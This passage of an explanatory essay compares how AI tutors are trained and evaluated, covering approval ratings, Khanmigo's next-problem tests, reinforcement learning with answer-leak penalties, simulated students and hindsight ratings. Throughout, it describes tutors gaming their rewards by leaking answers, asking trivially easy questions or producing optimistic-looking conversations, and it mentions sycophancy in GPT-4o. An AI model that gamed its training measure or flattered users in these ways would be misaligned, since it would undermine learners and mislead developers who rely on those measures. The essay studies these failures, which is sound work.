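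After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Collecting students' ratings later would help somewhat, because a student who rates a tutor after getting an exam back knows the grade. But the rating would still measure approval, and the student would still have to guess what the grade would have been with a different tutor. Students have guessed poorly about this in most of the experiments.

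### How much weight learning would need

A developer who had both kinds of data could combine them and give learning a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w)·approval + w·learning

Suppose that the answer-giving tutor leads by a on approval and the hint-based tutor leads by l on learning, both in standard deviations. The answer-giving tutor's overall lead is then (1 − w)·a − w·l. This falls to zero at the tipping point

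w* = a / (a + l)

With an approval gap of 0.5 SD and a learning gap of 0.18 SD, w* is 0.5/0.68, so the hint-based tutor comes out ahead only if learning gets more than about 74% of the weight. A developer who weighted approval and learning equally would choose the answer-giving tutor.

The 0.18 SD is the exam gap between the two tutors in Turkey. The 0.5 SD matches the ratings gap in a different study, of a robotics course, where the preferred tutor answered only after a student had asked a good enough question. No study has found both gaps for the same pair of tutors. With the smaller exam gap from the preregistered analysis in Turkey, 0.10 SD, the tipping point rises to 0.83. The Turkish students also rated the hint-based tutor higher, so with their ratings it wins at any weight and there is no tipping point.

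The formula also treats one SD of approval as equal in value to one SD of learning, which the data cannot justify. One SD is a large difference in test scores but may be less than one point on a five-point rating scale. A school and a software company could reasonably disagree about how many SDs of approval are worth one SD of learning, and would then need different weights to express the same priorities.

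How training measures learning matters as much as how heavily it weights learning. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor trained on a reward that combined a simulated student's success at solving problems with a penalty for poor teaching. Without the penalty, the student succeeded most often, but only because the tutor leaked answers. A larger penalty reduced both the leaks and the student's success. This shows that a score for student success can reward giving answers, just as a thumbs-up can, although user approval was not part of this trade-off.

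Scores from a later test taken without the tutor would avoid that problem, but they are much harder to train on. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that such signals arrive late, after many messages, any of which might have caused the result. A thumbs-up is easy to collect and arrives within seconds, so training will tend to rely mostly on approval unless a company deliberately measures learning.

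### Twenty assistants and two kinds of student

If preference training has already pushed assistants toward full solutions, they should be worse at giving hints even when a student asks for them. The best available evidence is *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 20 language models. In the mathematics part, each model tutored simulated students on up to 205 problems, from school competitions to olympiad proofs.

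Language models played the students according to six profiles. In three of them, the student wanted a hint and then a chance to try the next step, and in the other three, the student wanted to see the method demonstrated before using it. The tutor could not see the profile and had to work out from the conversation what the student wanted. A separate model then gave the tutor full, half or no credit for providing the kind of help the student preferred.

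On the same problems, the tutors averaged 86.6 out of 100 with students who wanted demonstrations and 75.3 with students who wanted hints. All 20 tutors scored higher with the students who wanted demonstrations, by an average of 11.3 points (95% interval 10.3 to 12.4). The gap was the same when counting only problems where the tutor got the mathematics right with all six students, so the tutors' mathematical mistakes don't explain it.

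In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna led both kinds of student to the correct sum. The student who wanted a demonstration saw an example and then applied it. For the student who wanted a hint, the tutor did the entire setup, which was the part the student wanted to try, and left only the final arithmetic.

We would expect this if users' approval had taught assistants to be as complete as possible. But Deng and colleagues tested finished products and did not compare any model before and after preference training. Other parts of training could have had the same effect. Developers also train models to solve mathematics problems in full and to imitate example replies, which often contain complete solutions.

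Hints are also harder to give. A demonstration can succeed if the tutor writes out a clear solution, which these models do very well. To give a good hint, the tutor has to work out which step the student wants to take and stop just before it, and one message that reveals too much can spoil the conversation. Human tutors might show a similar gap without any preference training.

The students' profiles also differed in more ways than the help they wanted. For instance, one student who wanted hints was frustrated, and one who wanted demonstrations was anxious. Models played the students and graded the tutors, so real students might have been more or less satisfied. A score of 75.3 is not low, so current assistants usually adapt at least partly to a request for hints.

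A company could test directly what causes the gap by having the same simulated students use one model at several points in its training. The gap should widen during preference training if that training is the cause, but should already exist beforehand if the cause is the difficulty of giving hints.

### Users who want an answer and not a lesson

Many people who ask a chatbot to solve an equation are not trying to learn algebra. An engineer may just need the number, and a parent may be checking a child's homework. For them, l is zero and the formula gives a tipping point of 1, so training should rely on approval alone. Making every chatbot give hints instead of answers would therefore be a bad response to the Turkish results.

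An engineer and a 15-year-old student can send the same message. A reward model given only the message and a reply will score that reply the same for both of them, and the score will reflect what most senders prefer. If most senders just want the answer, training will favor giving it to the student too. That is a good reason to keep tutoring separate from general use, as study modes do, and to train the tutor on different data.

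Withholding an answer can also be paternalistic, especially toward adults. A college student who asks for a worked solution may have tried the problem for an hour, may learn well from examples, or may have a more important exam the next day. The tutor usually doesn't know these things, though the student does. Lower average test scores are a reason to warn the student, but they don't show that refusing would help that particular student.

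The objection is weaker when the student has agreed to the limit. Someone who turns on a study mode has asked not to get the answer immediately. Many students also accept limits in principle. In Ma and colleagues' survey, 55.6% thought that programming courses should allow AI with conditions, 20.0% preferred a mostly open policy and 7.8% wanted a ban. Schools already decide when children can use calculators or see the answer key, and choosing a tutor that withholds solutions during class is a similar decision.

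Giving answers by default also overrides some students' preferences. In the illustration above, a third of students preferred hints, but training gave them direct help 95% of the time because most other users preferred answers and because of the company's choice of β. Ma and colleagues suggest that neither full system control nor full student control works well, since students may resent the first and may use the second to turn off every limit. A reasonable compromise is to explain how seeing the solution is likely to hurt learning and then let adults see it.

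The simplest solution may be for users to say what they want, but a tutor can also infer it from their reactions. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor with one version trained to explain and another trained to ask questions. Before each reply, software chose between them based on how the student was reacting. When a simulated student's preference changed mid-lesson, the tutor could respond from its next turn. Students accepted 76.7% of its turns without complaint, compared with 79.2% for a tutor that knew about the change in advance.

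That adaptation is impressive, and it would spare a student who wants explanations from endless questions. But stating a goal doesn't ensure that the assistant will follow it, as the lower scores for hints in PersonaChatBench show. A student's goal for the term can also conflict with what the same student wants late at night. "Just tell me" may come from someone who is stuck and needs an explanation, or from someone who has stopped trying. A tutor that switches to explaining will please both students. Shen and colleagues measured how well the tutor fit students' preferences but didn't measure learning, so we can't tell from their results which of the two it would have helped.

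## Tutors trained or tuned on measures of learning

Developers who don't want to train or tune a tutor on students' approval need another measure. Scores on later tests without AI take a long time to collect, so attempts so far have mostly used faster measures, such as the student's answer to the next problem, a simulated student's success, or an expert's opinion.

### Khan Academy and the next problem

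From October 2025 to April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 substantive tests of changes to Khanmigo, its hint-based tutor, comparing each changed version with the existing one across more than 15 million conversations in total. A main goal was to improve next-item correctness, which Khan Academy measures within the same session and only for students who try the next problem without asking Khanmigo again.

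Khan Academy's staff changed the tutor's instructions, the information it received or the model it ran on, but did not train a model on these results. They kept a change if it had more than a 95% chance of being an improvement and did not harm the other measures they monitored. One of those measures was how often Khanmigo gave away the final answer before the student had submitted an attempt, so staff would not keep a version that did better simply by telling students more.

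Giving Khanmigo more information about the student raised next-item correctness in two tests. A summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised it by 3.4%. Telling Khanmigo which prerequisite skills the student had not mastered, and having it offer a short review of them, raised it by 2.7%. Khan Academy's summary describes a "six-percentage-point improvement", apparently the sum of the two, but the full paper gives percentage changes rather than percentage points. If 60% of students solved the next problem before, a 3.4% increase would raise that to about 62%.

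*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) also shows how uncertain these gains are. The 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 5.2% for the smaller gain and from −0.4% to 7.2% for the larger one. A change can pass Khan Academy's rule even when its interval includes zero, because the rule depends only on the chance that the change is better, while the interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. The paper also reports a 3.4% gain (interval from zero to 6.8%) from switching the hidden component that checks Khanmigo's mathematics from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in five months, so a few of the changes it kept probably did nothing.

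The review of prerequisites led the tutor to give more help. In one example, a student multiplying two-digit numbers said, "I don't know how to do this". The old version asked the student to calculate 30 × 40. The new version first worked through a different problem, 23 × 14, in full, and then invited the student to try the original one. Students did better on the next problem after seeing a complete solution to a different one.

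Giving away fewer answers did not reliably help. When Khan Academy moved Khanmigo's main replies from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, answer giveaways fell by 97%, but Udeshi and colleagues report no significant change in next-item correctness. Khanmigo was already supposed to withhold answers, so giveaways may have been too rare for the reduction to matter much. Students could also read prewritten step-by-step hints on the same page.

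### Why the next problem is a short-term measure

Solving the next problem alone is much better evidence of learning than a thumbs-up. But because that problem is of the same kind and comes minutes later, a student who has just solved x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with help may solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 by repeating the steps, and may forget them within days.

The measure also leaves out students who ask for help again or stop working. Suppose 100 students try the next problem alone and 60 solve it. If a new version leads 10 of the other 40 to ask Khanmigo for help instead, the score rises from 60% to 67% (60 out of 90), though nobody has learned more. Khan Academy could check for this by also reporting how many students reach the next problem and try it alone.

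In most of these tests, Khan Academy assigned a version of the tutor to each conversation, so the same student might get the old version one day and the new one the next. This is an efficient way to compare students' answers to the next problem, but it makes it impossible to attribute a student's later exam score to either version. To compare exam scores, Khan Academy would have to keep each student on one version, as it already does when it tests large changes to the interface.

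Udeshi and colleagues found that after a change made the tutor give away fewer answers, some students quickly worked out new ways to get answers from it, and part of the improvement disappeared. A trial lasting one or two weeks will miss some of this adaptation.

A Khan Academy test shows how much the choice of measure matters. The company limited what the component that checks the mathematics could pass on to the tutor. Answer giveaways fell by 85.5% and students exchanged 7.7% more messages, but the share of students who seemed to be thinking actively fell by 18%. The researchers' impression was that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. A company that measured active thinking instead of message counts might have rejected the change, even though the tutor gave away far fewer answers.

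### Rewarding help and penalizing answers

Unlike product tests, reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself. The updates work as in preference training, but the score, called a reward, depends on how well the student does instead of on what people like. This takes thousands of practice conversations, so researchers usually have another language model play the student.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, the simulated student attempts the problem several times after the conversation, and other language models judge whether the tutor revealed the solution or was otherwise unhelpful. The reward is

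reward = share of attempts that are correct − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, 0 otherwise)

The number λ is the penalty for bad teaching, which here means telling the student the answer. Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time after being told the answer and 50% of the time after hints. With λ = 0, the tutor's average reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.5 for hinting. With λ = 0.5, the reward for telling falls to 0.4, below the reward for hinting. The two rewards are equal at λ = 0.4, the difference between the two success rates.

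The results follow this logic fairly closely:

| Penalty λ | Increase in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor revealed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

A penalty of 0.5 removed nearly three quarters of the leaks and lowered success by only about 5 points, so most of the leaking had not been necessary even for the student's score. Further reductions in leaks came with larger drops in success. Tutors trained with small penalties also used shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to a fragment like "2+3=?".

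The simulated student in this experiment retried the same problem with the whole conversation still in view, so its score is close to a practice score. This setup also explains why revealing the answer worked so well.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded something even more immediate, the chance that the student's next reply would be correct. They collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a conversation and scored them:

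score = λ × predicted chance of a correct reply + (1 − λ) × rating for good teaching

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. One model predicted the student's reply, and GPT-4o rated the teaching, including whether the tutor withheld the answer. The researchers then used preference training to make a small model favor the higher-scoring tutor replies, with the preferences coming from a formula instead of from users.

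With equal weights, the predicted chance of a correct reply rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors in the data. The trained model's teaching rating was 9.37 out of 10, close to GPT-4o's 9.40. Putting more weight on correct replies generally lowered the teaching rating.

The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. The human tutor pointed out the mistake and told the student to try again, which had a predicted success rate of 33%. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen and left the rest to the student (59%). The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" (84%). Breaking a problem into manageable steps is good tutoring up to a point, but a student can answer that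 last question by halving 50, without understanding profit.

### Testing the student on a different problem

A better test would use a new problem and take away the tutor's answers. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) built such a test for simulated students in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Macina and Sachan had also worked on the tutor with the λ penalty.

After the conversation, the simulated student gets a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. It can reread its own messages, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. A student that only replied "thanks" when the tutor stated that x is 2 or 3 would have nothing useful to reread, while one that wrote out how to find the factors could use those notes on the new equation.

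The reward compares the student's success on the variant with its success before any tutoring. When the student improves, the formula is

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. Dividing the increase by the room for improvement avoids penalizing a tutor whose students already know a lot.

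A tutor trained only on the simulated gain still gave the solution in 61% of conversations, and its gain was the same as that of a tutor that did not. Giving the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, and Macina and colleagues point out that training does not remove a habit that goes unpenalized. They had to add a fixed penalty for any conversation containing a handed-over solution or a factual error.

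Rewarding a tutor for learning favors hints only to the extent that giving answers reduces learning as measured by the test used. Giving answers apparently did not reduce learning for these simulated students.

The hidden-notes test also treats everything the tutor wrote as forgotten. This is a strong assumption, since Contractor and Reyes's students still remembered many facts a week after learning them with a chatbot. It is more reasonable for procedures, where students have to do the steps themselves.

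The trained tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, though the reward did not explicitly include this. It also stopped assigning independent work. Each practice conversation covered a single problem, so training could not reward the tutor for making the student less dependent on it later, which a teacher would consider the main purpose of the job.

### How simulated students differ from real ones

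The underlying abilities of a language model playing a student stay fixed, so it does not learn in the ordinary sense. It does better after tutoring only because the conversation contains something useful. It also never gets bored or switches to another chatbot.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, took conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, had models write the student's next message, and compared it with what the student had actually written. GPT-4.1, told to act like a student, made the same kind of move as the real student, such as answering or asking a question, 50% of the time. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 reproduced it only 2% of the time. Models trained on real conversations did better, but the best matched only 8% of the mistakes.

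This test is harsh, since a real student might not make the same mistake twice. Still, a tutor trained on the wrong mistakes may learn to correct ones that few students make. For example, any teacher would recognize a forgotten minus sign in x² − 5x + 6 = 0, but a strong language model may never make that mistake.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on the records of individual chess players. The simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. The researchers then used a simulator's responses to train a chess tutor, which experts rated as more accurate, better at guiding and more personalized than a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

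The simulators also moved to the recommended answer after guidance 91% of the time. They were scored against the correct move, not the move the real player made after getting advice, so a simulator that always learned from guidance would score 100%, even though real players don't always learn from it. The experts judged the tutor's replies, so the experiment does not show that chess players improved.

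*PEARL* (2026) pursues a similar goal with more elaborate simulated students, each given a set level of knowledge, ways of thinking and ability to learn. It rewards the tutor for correctness, good teaching and emotional support across the whole conversation. Its tutor did best among the open models tested, but a reward with more parts can still reinforce the wrong behavior if the simulated students respond unrealistically.

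### When the training met real students

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a tutoring system on simulated students and then tested it with real ones. The system chose among 20 sets of tutoring instructions based on the subject. One set, for example, had the student explain the idea back to the tutor. A language model judged each conversation by answering 14 yes-or-no questions about qualities such as the student's understanding and curiosity. The researchers weighted each question by how well its answers matched people's judgments of whether the student had learned.

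With simulated students, the trained software scored 0.694, clearly better than the tutoring company's usual instructions, which scored 0.647. The researchers then tested it with 359 Dutch high-school students, after less simulated training and with daily updates from real conversations. It scored 0.565, and the usual instructions scored 0.569. Students did a practice exercise after 19.1% of conversations when the software used the instructions it rated highest, and after 19.6% with the usual ones. When it sometimes picked others at random, they did so after 28.1%, but that difference could be due to chance. Longer conversations got about three turns shorter, which may have saved students some time.

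Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had much better results without changing the chatbot. Their algorithm chose the difficulty of each student's next practice problem. The team included Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who had led the Turkish experiment. The researchers randomly assigned students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools to either problems picked by the algorithm or a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same hint-based tutor.

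The algorithm used several signs of how well a student was doing, including the number of serious attempts and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. It then simulated possible sequences of problems and chose the next problem from the sequence with the highest predicted mastery. It therefore optimized an estimate of later ability rather than success on the current problem.

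On a supervised written exam without devices, students with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28). That is nearly as large as the exam gap between the answer-giving and hint-based tutors in Turkey, and it was measured at the end of a course rather than minutes after practice. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students with Python experience gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, mainly because it excludes students who dropped out or were flagged for cheating. Dropout was similar in both groups.

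Students in the two groups completed about the same number of problems, but those with the algorithm spent more time on them and had better conversations with the chatbot. This is encouraging for hint-based tutors because it suggests that students ask for answers less when the problem is at the right level. The result provides little evidence about how to train the tutor's replies, which were the same for everyone.

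### LearnLM and OpenAI's measurement suite

Google trained LearnLM on a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data, according to *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. Scarlatos and colleagues, reviewing ways to include students in a tutor's training, cite Google's approach as one in which experts played the students. So the human judgment behind LearnLM seems to have come more from teaching experts than from learners. Experts can spot a tutor that gives too much away, but because they already know the material, playing students can't show them whether a lesson would still hold up a week later.

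With the simulated student from the λ experiment, one version of LearnLM revealed the solution in only 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's success by just 4.3 points. The researchers suspected that it withheld too much. Yet real students on Eedi did better with a supervised version of LearnLM than with prewritten hints. The versions and tasks differed, but a developer who relied on the simulated results might have abandoned a good tutor.

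In March 2026, OpenAI announced its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which is meant to measure changes in students over months. OpenAI developed it with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research center. Software finds moments in de-identified conversations when a student is learning something, and grades whether the student reached their objective and whether the model taught well. Other graders track changes in the same student's persistence, planning and checking of their work over time. Students also take standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and schools can add exam scores.

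OpenAI announced a study of the suite among nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The study could detect quite small effects if it randomly assigns enough of the students. To show whether withholding answers helps, it would also need to give some students ordinary ChatGPT and others study mode, but the announcement does not describe the comparison groups.

Developers should trust some parts of the suite much more than others, and the exam scores most, because they are the hardest to fake. A student who wants to finish a worksheet will do so fastest with a tutor that gives answers, so grading tutors on whether students reach their objectives could reward the behavior that study mode is meant to prevent. Grading tutors on good teaching would partly correct for this, but it would reward them for looking like good teachers.

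OpenAI intends to use the suite to help improve its models as well as to evaluate them. It also says it plans to train study mode's behavior into its main models. If it uses the suite to train that behavior, the weight it gives each measure will matter as much as the weight on approval did in the previous section. OpenAI says that no single measure is right for everyone and that educators should guide the trade-offs.

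### Ratings given after the consequences

Another option is to keep asking people for their opinion, but only once they know how things turned out. This is how Liang and colleagues improved their chatbots' advice. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), works like this for shopping:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
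2. Another model works out what happens next, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The customer sees this outcome and only then judges which of two chatbot conversations was better.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on those judgments.

The researchers also tried the results on 200 people. Each dealt with a chatbot trained either on immediate judgments or on hindsight, and rated it twice, before and after finding out whether the product met their requirements:

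| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots in the first row apart until they learned the outcome, which is worrying for anyone who relies on ratings.

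In tutoring, the outcome would be the student's result on an unassisted test. After a session on x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model would predict whether the student could solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 alone the following week. The student or a teacher would see the prediction before rating the session. A student who liked being given the answer might rate the session lower after reading that they would probably get the later problem wrong.

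Liang and colleagues could keep the chatbot's words out of the simulation because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on them. The chatbot therefore had no way to make the outcome look better than it was. But what a student learns does depend on the tutor's words, so the forecasting model has to read the conversation. The tutor could then learn to write conversations that produce optimistic forecasts, for instance by getting the student to type out correct steps without understanding them.

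The forecast of test scores would need regular checks against real tests, especially after each round of training. If it were accurate enough, a developer could also reward the predicted score directly instead of using the ratings. The ratings would still help distinguish users with different goals, since an engineer who only needed a number won't care about failing a later quiz.

### Delay, cost, noise and shortcuts

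No measure here is fast, cheap, accurate and hard to game at once:

| What the developer tries to improve | Delay | Cost | Main source of error | How a tutor could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item correctness | Minutes | Low for a company with many students | Small effects, and students who leave or ask again | Teach a routine for one type of problem, or lose the weaker students |
| Predicted next reply | None | Low | The prediction model | Ask very easy questions |
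| Simulated student's later success | None | Computing time | Unrealistic mistakes and learning | Reveal the answer, or suit the simulator |
| Expert judgment | Hours or days | High | Disagreement between experts | Look like a good teacher |
| Rating after a forecast | Seconds | Computing time and raters | The forecast | Make the conversation look successful |
| Unassisted exam | Weeks or months | High | Everything else that affects grades | Teach only what is on the exam |

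Expert judgment can be inconsistent. When Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues asked two university students to rank tutor replies by how likely they were to produce a correct answer, their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). The students agreed somewhat more about teaching quality, but still not much.

The exam is the best measure but the hardest to use, because detecting small differences in scores takes many students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions of a tutor, a developer needs roughly 16/d² students per version. For a difference of 0.1 SD, that is 1,600 students per version, or 3,200 in total, each using one version until the exam. Forty such tests, as many as Khan Academy ran in five months, would take 128,000 students if each took part in only one. Most changes to a prompt probably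 have smaller effects, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.

That is out of reach for most researchers, but not for the largest companies. Khan Academy's Khanmigo averages 269,000 interactions each weekday, and ChatGPT has far more student users. It is harder to get the exam scores, which belong to schools, and to keep students on one version for a whole term.

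Instead of running an exam for every change, a developer could use next-item correctness to find promising versions, then give a few very different ones to separate groups of students for a term and compare their exam scores. If the versions whose students did best on the next problem also had the best exam scores, next-item correctness would be a reasonable guide for the next forty changes. If not, the developer would learn that they had been improving the wrong thing. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* found that researchers often evaluate how well tutors appear to teach, much less often whether people learn, and least often whether they remember what they learned or can use it on new problems.
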